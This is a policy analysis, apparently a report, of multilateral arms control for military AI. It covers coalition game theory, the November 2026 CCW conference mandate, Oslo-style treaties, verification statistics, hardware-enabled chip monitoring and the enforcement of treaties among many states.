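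Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect only after a set number of states, or certain named states, have ratified it, so one state's refusal can block the whole agreement. If all ten states must ratify, each gets 1.40 by joining and 0 by refusing, so it joins. But if one state refused, the other nine would still get 1.16 each by going ahead without it, and the tenth would get 2.16. A state that expects the others to waive the clause will therefore hold out. A clause that the parties cannot waive may prevent the treaty from ever taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 requires ratification by 44 named states, and it is still not in force because several of them have refused.

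Differences among states can make a coalition larger without adding much restraint. Grabisch and colleagues cite a 2013 study in which large stable coalitions appeared only if they included countries that contributed little to the common good. The equivalent for military AI would be a treaty with a hundred parties, most of which had no plans to build the weapons it banned.

Side payments also have limited effect when states are alike. Five founders could afford to pay a sixth state to join, but the six members would then have only 2.64 to divide, and each could get 1.20 by leaving. Giving all six enough to stay would take 7.20. Carlo Carraro and Domenico Siniscalco showed in 1993 that side payments can enlarge a coalition if the founders first commit to staying. Side payments are more useful when states differ, because those that gain most from restraint can pay those that give up most.

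Grabisch and colleagues find that a penalty for leaving can also make larger coalitions stable. In the ten-state example, a member of a large coalition gains 0.76 by leaving when r is 2.4 and 0.52 when r is 4.8, so a penalty larger than that gain would keep it in. The penalty might be the loss of shared technology or military aid. It would not attract outsiders, and a state that fears being trapped might be less willing to join.

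The analogy with pollution is weakest when states are enemies. A ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whichever country emits it, but an autonomous weapon mainly threatens its owner's adversaries. A coalition that leaves out a member's chief rival is probably less stable than these models imply. One that includes both rivals may be more stable, since each knows that the other would respond if it left.

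### The trade-off between breadth and depth

Negotiators also choose how much restraint to ask for. An agreement's breadth is how many states join, and its depth is how much it changes what those states would otherwise do. Political scientists often argue that negotiators can get more of one only by accepting less of the other.

In an influential 1996 paper, George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that compliance with treaties may be high because most treaties ask for little that states would not have done anyway. They were responding to scholars who had concluded from high compliance that enforcement matters little. Endorsers of the 2023 Political Declaration on military AI, for example, promise oversight by senior officials, but the Pentagon had already required senior review of certain autonomous weapons since 2012. Full American compliance with that promise would therefore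 be weak evidence that the declaration had changed anything. A deeper treaty, which requires states to change more of what they do, gives its parties more to gain by cheating and so needs stronger enforcement.

Modest terms can still be worth having. Suppose that each of ten states chooses a level of restraint, q, which lowers its own payoff by q²/2, and that each unit of restraint raises every state's payoff by 1. A state acting alone chooses q = 1, because beyond that point it would lose more from further restraint than it gained. The members of a coalition of m states do best if each chooses q = m, because every unit benefits all m of them. Michael Finus and Stefan Maus, whose 2008 article Grabisch and colleagues cite, studied what happens when an agreement requires less than this. The results with these invented numbers are as follows.

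| Terms | Stable number of members | Restraint by each member | Total restraint by all ten states | Payoff to each member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | – | – | 10 | 9.5 for every state |
| Best for the members (q = m) | 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 |
| Half as strict (q = m/2) | 6 | 3 | 22 | 17.5 |
| A quarter as strict (q = m/4) | 10 | 2.5 | 25 | 21.9 |
| Full cooperation (not stable) | 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 |

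In this example, the broadest agreement achieves the most, even though it requires slightly less restraint from each member. It still requires two and a half times as much as a state would choose alone. If it required only what states would choose alone, all ten could join and nothing would change. The calculation also counts every state's restraint as equally valuable, which favours breadth. If two of the ten states had most of the advanced weapons, weakening the terms enough to attract the other eight would not be worthwhile.

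Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in 1998 that a group can reach deeper cooperation if the most committed states start it and admit others later. Suppose that five states would accept restrictions of up to 9, 8, 6, 4 and 1 on a ten-point scale. If all five write the text by consensus, its strictness cannot exceed 1. If the first three write it, they can agree on 6, and the fourth can join when its position changes or when membership becomes more attractive. A consensus rule then prevents the newcomer from weakening the terms, because the founders would object. But it also lets the newcomer block further tightening, so the founders should settle the terms that matter most to them before they admit anyone else.

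Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off arises only when every party has to accept the same terms. If each of the five states could accept as much restraint as it was willing to, the least willing would add a little without reducing anyone else's. Arms control has precedents for setting different terms, such as the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain.

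Limits on weapons are a harder case because a state's willingness to accept one often depends on what its enemies accept. The state at 9 might fall back to 2 if it learned that its main rival had chosen 1. Gilligan's argument probably applies better to rules that benefit a state whatever its rivals do, such as testing AI systems before using them, than to limits on weapons that two enemies would use against each other.

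Evidence on the trade-off between membership and strictness is mixed and comes mostly from outside arms control. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* (Bearce, Chernoff and Eldredge, 2021) reports that the few studies comparing agreements at their creation found little sign of it. In one sample, agreements with more members had stricter written terms. Bearce and colleagues instead examined whether an agreement loses its effect as it grows, in the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT, from 1948) and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO, from 1995). They used a standard statistical model to estimate how much more two countries traded when both were members. Both institutions increased trade most when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as membership grew until it was no longer statistically significant.

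Bearce and colleagues blame consensus decision-making. Members could not agree to ban new kinds of protection, so governments that had cut tariffs turned to other trade barriers and undervalued currencies. Under the GATT, a country that lost a dispute could also block the ruling against it. The WTO removed that veto, but any member can still block appointments to its appeals body. By December 2019, American objections had left that body with one judge, two short of the three it needs to hear a case.

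These results fit a trade-off, but they do not isolate the effect of the number of members. Membership grew over time, and Bearce and colleagues acknowledge that the GATT's first negotiations made the easiest tariff cuts, so the agreement's effect might have faded even if nobody else had joined. The lesson about substitution is probably the most useful one for military AI. If a consensus text banned only weapons that fire with no human involvement, an army could add a token approval step and go on much as before.

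The trade record also includes a large exception, the negotiations that created the WTO, which deepened the rules among roughly a hundred members. Bearce and colleagues attribute the agreement to pressure from the United States and the European Community. When powerful states want stricter rules, they can therefore overcome the obstacles that consensus creates. But in the talks on autonomous weapons, some of the most powerful states object to such rules.

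### The CCW conference of November 2026

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons has five protocols, each covering a category of weapon, and a state can belong to the convention without accepting all of them. This resembles the flexibility that Gilligan recommended, except that the parties adopt new protocols by consensus, so a state can block rules it would not have to accept.

In October 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a protocol on autonomous weapons. They wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft by the end of that year (Løvold, 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, then offered a slower schedule of 15 days in each of the next two years (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028,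 CCW committee chair proposes*). Løvold's reports are the most detailed account of how the text changed, but he works for Lex International, an advocacy group that supports a treaty, so his reading of governments' motives calls for some caution.

The parties decided the matter at their Seventh Review Conference, in Geneva from 16 to 21 November. *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a count by the campaigners Stop Killer Robots halfway through the conference, suggests wide support for binding rules. Jurist, a legal news service, describes the same 98 states more loosely as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one. Either way, a clear majority favoured going further than the conference did. Supporters argued that the existing laws of war were not designed for automated decisions about targets.

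The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, according to The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026). The American delegation preferred voluntary norms, while Russia contended that existing law already covers autonomous weapons. Russia also used procedure to resist them. Before the conference, diplomats expected it to challenge the practice of letting observer organisations speak. Løvold warned in *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty* (2026) that this could delay the substantive debate by a day or more. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and on the last scheduled day it repeatedly raised objections and proposed minor amendments.

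*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the proposed mandate weakened over the final two days.

| When | What the draft mandate asked for |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiations on a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | To "negotiate" or "consider and formulate" a protocol or an "instrument or instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol", largely to specify and codify existing law |
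| Friday night | First a protocol, then an instrument with the presumption of a protocol, then one with "binding and non-binding elements" |
| About 2:00 on Saturday | To "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| By 3:30 on Saturday | To "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

The supporters made most of the concessions because they could not outvote the objectors, and without an agreed text they would have had no mandate. The head of the Russian delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. Whether or not this was true, it was an effective position under a consensus rule, because the other delegations had to compromise or leave without an agreement. Brazil's ambassador, whose country had co-sponsored the stronger proposal, was among those urging compromise on the final day.

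Under the adopted mandate, a group of government experts will draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and the parties will decide afterwards whether to make it binding. Objectors will therefore have two chances to block the text, first in the expert group and then when the parties decide its legal form.

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the mandate a significant step forward in a release that Ziegler (2026) reproduces in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, also praised it but said the glass might be half full or half empty, according to the Associated Press. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. The mandate is some progress because it lets the expert group draft an instrument, whereas the group's previous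 task was to formulate elements of one. But it does not require any army to change what it does.

A voting rule would probably have produced a mandate for a treaty. It would not have made Russia or the United States join one.

### Going ahead without the main military powers

Governments have taken negotiations outside the CCW over a similar deadlock before. In November 2006 its parties could not agree to negotiate a ban on cluster munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area. Many bomblets fail to explode at first and kill civilians later. Norway invited willing states to Oslo the following February, and 46 of them pledged to conclude a treaty by the end of 2008, in what became known as the Oslo process. The rules of its final conference, in Dublin in May 2008, allowed a two-thirds vote if consensus failed. The 107 participating states adopted the text without a vote, but a reluctant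 state had to bargain knowing that the others could go ahead without it.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, stockpiling and transfer of these weapons. It took effect in 2010, after 30 states had ratified it, and had more than 110 parties in 2025. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel never joined. Negotiators also loosened the terms to keep American allies in the treaty, letting parties take part in military operations alongside states that still use cluster munitions.

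The convention clearly changed what its parties did. By the end of 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, almost 1.5 million cluster munitions containing about 179 million bomblets. Its effect on outsiders is less certain. Textron, the last American manufacturer, announced in 2016 that it would stop making the weapons, which may partly reflect the stigma. But Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine since 2022, Ukraine has also used them, and the United States began supplying them to Ukraine in 2023.

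Supporters of a separate treaty on autonomous weapons can argue that it would be faster. The Oslo process took 22 months from the first meeting to the signing ceremony, and the CCW's experts have about as long to produce a text that may never become binding. A separate process could also begin with the states willing to accept strict terms and admit others later, as Downs, Rocke and Barsoom recommended. It would have many potential participants, since 163 countries voted for the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons in October 2026. The Assembly could convene the negotiations, as it did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which 122 states voted to adopt. No nuclear-armed state took part in that process.

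The main objection is that the treaty would bind the states whose restraint matters least. In the earlier example of two leading developers and a hundred other states, restraint by all hundred is worth half as much as restraint by one leader. States may also have to give up more by joining than they did in 2008. Many of the cluster munitions that parties gave up were old, while autonomous drones are becoming more useful. A country that borders Russia may be unwilling to renounce them if Russia does not. Stigma may also be less effective, because an unexploded bomblet is recognisable evidence, whereas the wreckage of a drone may not show whether a person approved the strike.

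A separate treaty could also make a later agreement with the major powers harder. In 2011 the United States and others proposed a CCW protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980. It was much weaker than the Oslo convention, but it would have covered large stockpiles in countries that had refused to join that convention. About fifty states opposed the protocol. Many of them were parties to the Oslo convention and feared the protocol would legitimise newer cluster munitions. The talks collapsed, so this time the consensus rule blocked a weak agreement. Whether this was a loss depends on how much those countries would have used the older weapons, which is hard to know.

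The case for an Oslo-style treaty on autonomous weapons is therefore stronger if some significant producers would join. Turkey or Ukraine would add more to the treaty than dozens of states with no such weapons, and none of the seven states behind the October proposal is a leading developer of them. Negotiators could reassure early joiners with a clause that keeps the treaty from entering into force until certain producers have ratified it. But that would give those producers much the same power to block the treaty that Russia and the United States have in the CCW.

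## Detecting violations among many parties

Each party to an agreement needs to know whether the others are keeping it. The evidence on how the number of parties affects this comes from probability, formal models, and inspections under nuclear and chemical treaties. The arithmetic applies to any weapon, but the inspection record is less applicable to military AI, because inspectors can seal a container of uranium but not a program that its owner can copy.

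### From declaration to finding

Verification usually begins with a declaration, in which a party lists what it has and where it keeps it. Inspectors visit some of the listed sites and compare them with the list. Analysts then use satellite images, samples and other information to look for anything the party left out. Finally, someone has to decide whether the evidence amounts to a violation.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) follows these steps to check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it applied these checks, which it calls safeguards, in 190 states. Its results for that year, reprinted in Energy Jobline's *IAEA Applied Safeguards for 190 States* (2025), often fell short of full assurance. For 75 states that had granted it broad access, the agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. For another 61 with equally broad access,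 it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still looking for undeclared material. It reached the same limited conclusion for 31 states that had not granted the broader access.

Inspectors can also lose the ability to reach any conclusion. In January 2026 the IAEA warned Iran that without declarations and access it could not rule out the diversion of declared material. In February the IAEA stopped all inspections there. The matter then went to the agency's 35-state Board of Governors. A resolution that the IAEA (2026) circulated notes "with grave concern" that inspectors had gone nearly a year without access to uranium Iran had previously declared.

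In a two-party agreement, each party judges the other's conduct for itself. In a larger agreement, a group of governments usually has to agree on whether a violation occurred, and some of them may be allies of the accused.

### Pairs of states and central inspectorates

If each of n states monitors every other, there are n(n − 1) monitoring relationships, so the work grows much faster than the membership. New START let the United States and Russia each inspect the other up to 18 times a year. The table applies that rate to larger groups and compares the totals with those for a central inspectorate that visits each party 18 times a year.

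| Parties | Pairs of states | Inspections a year if every party inspects every other | Inspections a year by a central inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 5 | 10 | 360 | 90 |
| 20 | 190 | 6,840 | 360 |
| 128 | 8,128 | 292,608 | 2,304 |

The figure of 16,256 monitoring relationships among 128 parties overstates the burden of mutual inspection, because many parties, such as Uruguay and Latvia, have little reason to inspect each other. If each party watched only the four rivals that worried it most, there would be 512 relationships. But nobody would watch some states, and a violator could move its banned work there. A central inspectorate covers these states too.

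The IAEA works on roughly the scale in the last column. In 2025, it carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other field checks in 191 states, almost 16 per state on average, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). It also maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals. *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets aside €171.4 million for nuclear verification in 2026, or about €0.9 million per state.

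The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has 193 member states, inspects the chemical industry much less often. It planned 210 industry inspections for 2026, or about one per member, down from 241 per year before the pandemic, according to the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025).

These averages don't show that a large group could monitor armed forces cheaply. New START's inspectors counted warheads on missiles at military bases, whereas the IAEA mostly visits civilian facilities in states without nuclear weapons, and the 210 OPCW visits are to chemical companies. An inspectorate for military AI would need access more like New START's, in many more countries.

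Both arrangements also depend on the largest powers. New START inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency process, as the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* recounts. A central inspectorate can keep working when one party refuses access, but it can run out of money. The United States and China owe 45% of the IAEA's budget between them and have increasingly paid late, according to nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). In June 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, warned that without significant payments soon it could not meet its legal obligations. An inspectorate for military AI might well depend for money on the same two governments it would most need to inspect.

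### False alarms

Inspectors sometimes suspect a party that has done nothing wrong, perhaps because a clerk miscounted or a sensor failed. If each compliant party independently has a 1% chance of causing a false alarm in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm among n such parties that year is 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

| Parties | Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | Average years until the first one | Discount factor needed if the first alarm ends the agreement |
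|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2% | 50 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 10% | 10 | 0.55 |
| 50 | 39% | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 128 | 72% | 1.4 | No value is high enough |

The last column uses the two-state example in which each state arms for good after a violation and restraint lasts if the discount factor δ is at least ½. If false alarms also end the agreement, and p is the chance of one in a year, the condition becomes δ(1 − p) ≥ ½. With 69 or more parties, p exceeds ½, and even a perfectly patient state would cheat because the agreement would probably collapse within a year anyway. The calculation assumes that a state's payoffs don't depend on the number of parties and that inspectors catch every real violation within the year.

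A rule that ends the agreement at the first alarm might therefore work for two states but would be reckless for a hundred. The parties could demand stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but inspectors would then miss more violations. Suppose that inspectors give each party a suspicion score that averages 0 for compliant parties and 3 for violators, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. A threshold that flags 1% of compliant parties catches 75% of violators. With two compliant parties, that threshold gives about a 2% chance of at least one false alarm. To keep the chance at 2% with 128 parties, inspectors would have to raise the threshold until it caught only 27% of violators.

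It works better to have inspectors return to each flagged party and apply the original threshold to fresh evidence. The chance that any of 128 compliant parties fails both tests is then only 1.3%, while a violator fails both 56% of the time. This adds little work, because inspectors would revisit only one or two parties a year on average. However, the second check gives a violator more time, and it helps less if the same misleading evidence turns up both times.

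A single alarm is also weaker evidence in a large group where few parties have any reason to cheat. If exactly one of 128 parties is cheating, the single test would produce an average of 0.75 correct alarms and 1.27 false ones each year, so a flagged party would more likely be innocent than guilty.

The table assumes that false alarms occur independently across parties. If all parties use the same monitoring software, one fault could flag dozens of them at once. False alarms would then occur in fewer years than in the table, but each incident would be harder to resolve.

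### What inspectors learn besides compliance

For many governments, the greater worry about inspection is what else it might reveal. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must make a state's weapons transparent enough to assure its rival without exposing so much that the rival can exploit its weaknesses, and that often no level of monitoring does both.

In their model, state B could arm in secret while state A monitors it. Let λ be the chance that one period of secret arming succeeds, and k its cost. Let τ be the chance that A detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two states gain in total from an agreement, and G is what B would gain from being newly armed, compared with what it would get after being caught. The agreement can deter B from cheating in secret only if

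δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left side is the most B can expect to lose by cheating, which it would lose if A had given it the whole gain from the agreement. The right side is what B can expect to win. With the invented values δ = 0.95, S = 2, G = 10 and k = 0.2, A needs at least a 33% chance of detection each period if λ is 0.1. If λ doubles to 0.2 and nothing else changes, A needs 87%. Monitoring therefore has to be much closer for weapons that a state can build or switch on quickly, as it can with software.

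Coe and Vaynman call this minimum the transparency requirement. Their security requirement is the maximum, beyond which A learns so much that it would do better to attack or arm than to keep the agreement. The two states can agree only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

The historical cases fit this argument well. In the 1920s, battleships took years to build in open shipyards, so spies could check compliance with the Washington Naval Treaty without inspections. Limits on aircraft would have required inspectors in factories, because civilian plants could switch to making bombers. Britain opposed such visits, partly because they would have revealed how low its military stocks were.

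In the 1990s, UN inspectors in Iraq needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to the office that concealed weapons programmes. The same office handled Saddam's personal security. The CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow the regime. Iraq obstructed inspectors even after it had suspended its programmes, and American officials took the obstruction as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons.

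Careful design can sometimes limit how much inspections reveal. In talks on the 1987 treaty that banned intermediate-range missiles, the United States first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realised that it could not accept them itself. The two sides settled on narrower ones. At a Soviet missile plant, the Americans used a sensor that could tell whether a missile leaving the factory was of a banned type without revealing the technical details of the others.

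Coe and Vaynman model only two states, but their reasoning suggests that extra observers can make an agreement harder to reach. Suppose each observer has a 30% chance of spotting a violation and a 5% chance of passing a military secret to an enemy. Four observers would detect a violation 76% of the time and leak a secret 19% of the time. With twenty observers, detection would be almost certain, but the chance of a leak would be 64%. If 76% was already enough to deter cheating, the other sixteen would add unnecessary risk. The observers' nationality matters too, since India might accept an inspector from Brazil but not one from Pakistan.

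A central inspectorate can reduce the exposure by telling the parties only whether a state has complied. Coe and Vaynman note that this avoids the trade-off only if every party trusts the inspectorate to be impartial and to keep secrets. Wider membership may strengthen the inspectorate's reputation for impartiality, but it also gives more governments a reason to place their own people on its staff. The IAEA lets states reject individual inspectors, which offers some protection against spies but also lets a state with something to hide keep out the most experienced inspectors.

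### What the treaty record shows

Verified treaties are less common than the IAEA's prominence might suggest. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021, using a database at Uppsala University. Nearly 40% had no oversight. The rest provided for consultation between the parties, reports by each state on its own conduct, or verification by an independent body. States concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

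The analysis came from a two-day research event, so its categories deserve some caution. An agreement without formal oversight can still be easy to monitor. The Washington Naval Treaty, which would presumably count among the 40%, had no inspection provisions, but its parties could see one another's battleships. Wan and colleagues also list the American–Soviet SALT agreements among those that developed independent inspection, although each side relied on its own satellites.

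Wan and colleagues attribute the decline in verified agreements to a loss of trust among states. Coe and Vaynman consider trust less important, because sufficiently close monitoring can support an agreement between enemies if the monitoring does not endanger either of them. If distrust is the obstacle to agreements on military AI, governments may have to wait for relations to improve. But engineers may be able to reduce how much monitoring exposes, if that is the obstacle.

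Wan and colleagues do not break down their results by number of parties. *21st Century Trust Issues* (Moheb, 2021), an undergraduate thesis, examines how the number of parties relates to the number of verification methods, using agreements from 1925 to 2010. The relationship was contradictory across the full set of agreements, but among multilateral agreements, those with more parties tended to have more methods.

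Moheb suggests that most members of a large treaty do not have the weapons in question, so strict rules place little burden on them. The finding is some evidence against the idea that large agreements must have weak verification. But a count of methods does not measure how much inspectors can see, and a student thesis is weak evidence for a general rule. The explanation may also fit AI poorly, because data centre inspectors would enter businesses even in countries with no advanced weapons.

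### Applying this to AI

Coe and Vaynman contrast producing the material for nuclear bombs with making the bombs. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants, most of which have few other military secrets. Making the bombs is quick, small in scale and easy to disguise, and a state could do it at many military bases. The data centres that train the most advanced AI models resemble the plants, since they are large and use enormous amounts of electricity. Targeting software is more like bomb-making. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns during training, are even harder to control because anyone with access can copy them.

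Most recent proposals therefore start with chips and data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes pairing AI chips with a second processor that can prove to outsiders how the chip has been used and enforce rules on its future use. An international body would keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. Its staff would watch production and test a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand.

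If a state slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, that sample would include at least one of them 63% of the time, rising to more than 99% for 5,000 devices. But Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a thief might need to compromise only one device to extract a powerful model, and the sample would contain that device only 0.1% of the time. Random testing is therefore much better suited to catching a large secret training programme than to protecting model weights.

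Governments would also have to trust the second processor. If they could not agree on one design, Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival blocs could each supply their own, and the device would lock if the outputs differed. They think this would work best with two blocs, and that other countries could rely on it as long as the blocs did not collude. The number of rival blocs therefore matters more for this design than the number of parties. In their illustration, a second set of protections raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. At the same rate, five mutually suspicious blocs would add 25%, and any of them could disable the device with a faulty component.

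Plan A, a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project that Gan summarises, covers only two countries. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence and would pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each would declare its computing power, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and companies could train models only in audited clusters. Because few countries have frontier data centres, adding fifty more parties might create little extra inspection work.

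It is less clear whether inspectors could tell forbidden projects from ordinary AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes how dual-use technology complicates arms control in general. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligence project would be an easier case because it would look different from civilian AI and not be part of the wider economy. That seems optimistic now that the companies building the most advanced models also sell them to businesses and armed forces. The argument applies even less to drone software, which may run on commercial hardware.

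None of these checks would show how soldiers use a model. On 28 February 2026 an American missile destroyed an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and Iranian authorities recorded 168 deaths. Wan and colleagues cite an investigation in which Military Times blamed the strike on outdated information in the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's AI-based intelligence platform, which still classified the school as a military site.

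Internal records could show how carefully anyone had checked the target, but they would also reveal how American forces choose targets, which makes this a severe case of Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Armies could instead give a central body a digital fingerprint of each day's logs and disclose the relevant logs only after a disputed strike, perhaps to a small panel that reads them on behalf of all the parties. The fingerprint would expose later tampering without revealing the logs' contents, but it would not prove that the logs were complete or accurate when they were made.

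### How long monitoring stays affordable

Gan calculates how much monitoring two rivals would need during a 36-month pause in AI development and whether they would pay for it. If the follower cheats, the leader has to find out and resume its own work before the follower catches up. The time available for this, the response window w, starts at 12 months and shrinks even if both sides comply, because both keep adding computing power that a secret programme could use.

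In Gan's example, each state gets 2.5 from a mutual pause, 3.2 from a secret advance that the other does not answer, and 1.0 from an open race. Let m be the rate at which monitoring would uncover a secret advance, in findings per month. A cheating state then gets caught within the window with probability 1 − e^(−mw). Compliance is at least as good as cheating if

m ≥ ln[(3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0)]/w = 0.383/w.

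Monitoring reduces each state's payoff by 27m, and neither state will accept a reduction larger than the 1.5 it gains from the pause. So m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings per month needed to deter cheating | Affordable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.0319 | Yes |
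| 6 | 10.25 | 0.0374 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.0445 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.0539 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.0667 | No |

The window reaches the critical length at month 18.9. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains affordable through month 31.8. After that date the pause would end before a cheating follower could catch up, so the model no longer applies, though this does not mean the agreement would fail. If monitoring costs twice as much, the two states cannot afford an agreement at all.

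The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration. Gan takes other inputs from a scenario with a much higher risk of catastrophe. With that risk, the agreement works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not respond to a violation, and the follower knows it.

Deterrence is also a weak standard. At the start of the pause, the minimum monitoring needed to make cheating unprofitable on average would have only a 32% chance of catching a cheating follower in time. A government facing a decisive military threat may want more certainty. Raising that chance to 90% would take six times as much monitoring, far more than either state in the example would pay for.

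Coe and Vaynman doubt that budgets often prevent agreements, and the IAEA's €171.4 million is tiny compared with the trillions that states spend on their armed forces. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. A high figure would be easier to believe if it also included the secrets that monitoring exposes.

Gan does not consider a third state, but extending the formula shows that the result depends heavily on who does the monitoring. Suppose the payoffs stay the same and each of three states monitors the other two. Each then pays 54m instead of 27m, and the critical window doubles to 13.8 months. Since the window is only 12 months at the start, the agreement is never affordable. If the three states instead share a central inspectorate that watches each of them once, each still pays 27m, and the limit remains at month 18.9. The payoffs would probably change, though, since a successful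 violator would gain an advantage over two rivals instead of one.

A shared inspectorate could lose this advantage if its members took too long to act. In Gan's two-state example, a two-month delay between a finding and the response moves the last affordable date from month 18.9 to month 10.9. A council of many governments could easily take that long to agree on what inspectors had found. The inspectorate could publish its findings without waiting for a vote. Gan assumes that every finding is true, but in practice immediate publication would also spread false alarms before anyone could check them again.

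## Punishing violations among many parties

Detecting a violation deters states only if the other parties then leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. The theory of repeated games gives the clearest account of how the number of parties affects this threat of punishment. Because it assumes responses to violations that states often do not make in practice, this section checks it against a study of twentieth-century wars and three cases under chemical and nuclear treaties. None of this evidence involves military AI, but the findings on who votes, who blocks and who pays should carry over best, since the states involved would mostly be the same.

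### How patient the parties have to be

Suppose that n states play Zagare's arms race game every year. Each restrains itself as long as everyone has done so, and one violation ends all restraint for good. Everyone notices a violation within the year. A state that violates gains 1 − r/n in the first year. In every later year it loses r − 1, which is what universal restraint is worth to it. It therefore complies if

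δ ≥ (n − r)/[r(n − 1)].

The table applies this condition to two cases. In the first, a state that shows restraint loses 1 and creates a fixed benefit of 2, which the group divides. In the second, the state also loses 1, but its restraint gives every state 0.6, however many there are.

| Number of states | Discount factor needed if a benefit of 2 is divided | Discount factor needed if every state gets 0.6 |
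|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 (no dilemma) | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| 128 | just under 0.50 | 0.005 |

When the group divides a fixed benefit, a state always loses 1 a year if the agreement collapses, while the gain from cheating rises from 1/3 among three states towards 1. States therefore need more patience to comply as the group grows, though the patience threshold never passes 0.5. When every state gets the full 0.6, the gain from cheating stays at 0.4, but the loss from collapse rises from 0.2 a year with two states to 5 a year with ten, so even a very impatient government would comply in a large group.

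The effect of adding parties therefore depends on how the benefits spread. A larger membership should help an agreement on nuclear launch decisions more than one on border drones.

As in the two-state example, slow detection raises both thresholds, but it doesn't change this pattern. With a five-year delay, ten states need a discount factor of at least 0.85 if they divide a benefit of 2. If each state gets 0.6, ten states need at least 0.59 and two states need at least 0.92. False alarms do more damage to large groups, as the earlier calculation showed.

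The assumption that everyone punishes matters more, because a large group's advantage comes entirely from the number of states willing to punish. Suppose that only h of the other states arm in response to a violation and the rest continue as before. If every state gets 0.6 from each state's restraint, the threshold becomes 2/(3h). With ten states, it is 0.07 when all nine others respond but 0.67 when only one does, the same as in a two-state agreement. If the ten divide a benefit of 2, the threshold is 4/h, so even a very patient state would comply only if at least five others would respond to a violation.

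### Why parties hold back

Suppose one state cheats in the ten-state agreement where everyone gets 0.6. The other nine can carry out their threat to arm and get 0 each, or continue without the violator and get 4.4 each. They have every reason to talk to one another and agree to continue, so a state that foresees this can cheat safely. In a two-state agreement, however, the victim would get −0.4 by continuing alone and 0 by arming, so its threat to arm is credible.

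The nine could instead let one or two of them arm in response. Two responders would lower the threshold to 0.33, and they would be willing to respond because in this model a state gains by arming. But each responder would reduce every other party's payoff by 0.6 a year, and states that wanted to arm anyway would have a reason to find violations.

Targeted sanctions, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to the violator, avoid most of this harm to compliant states, but some state has to impose them. Suppose that a sanction would restore compliance, but the state imposing it would lose 1 a year. The nine compliant states together lose 5.4 a year from the violation, but each loses only 0.6, so each would rather leave the sanctioning to another. This is called second-order free-riding. Sanctions are meant to stop states from free-riding on others' restraint, but states can also free-ride on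 others' enforcement. The parties could agree to punish any state that fails to impose sanctions, but some state would have to enforce that rule too.

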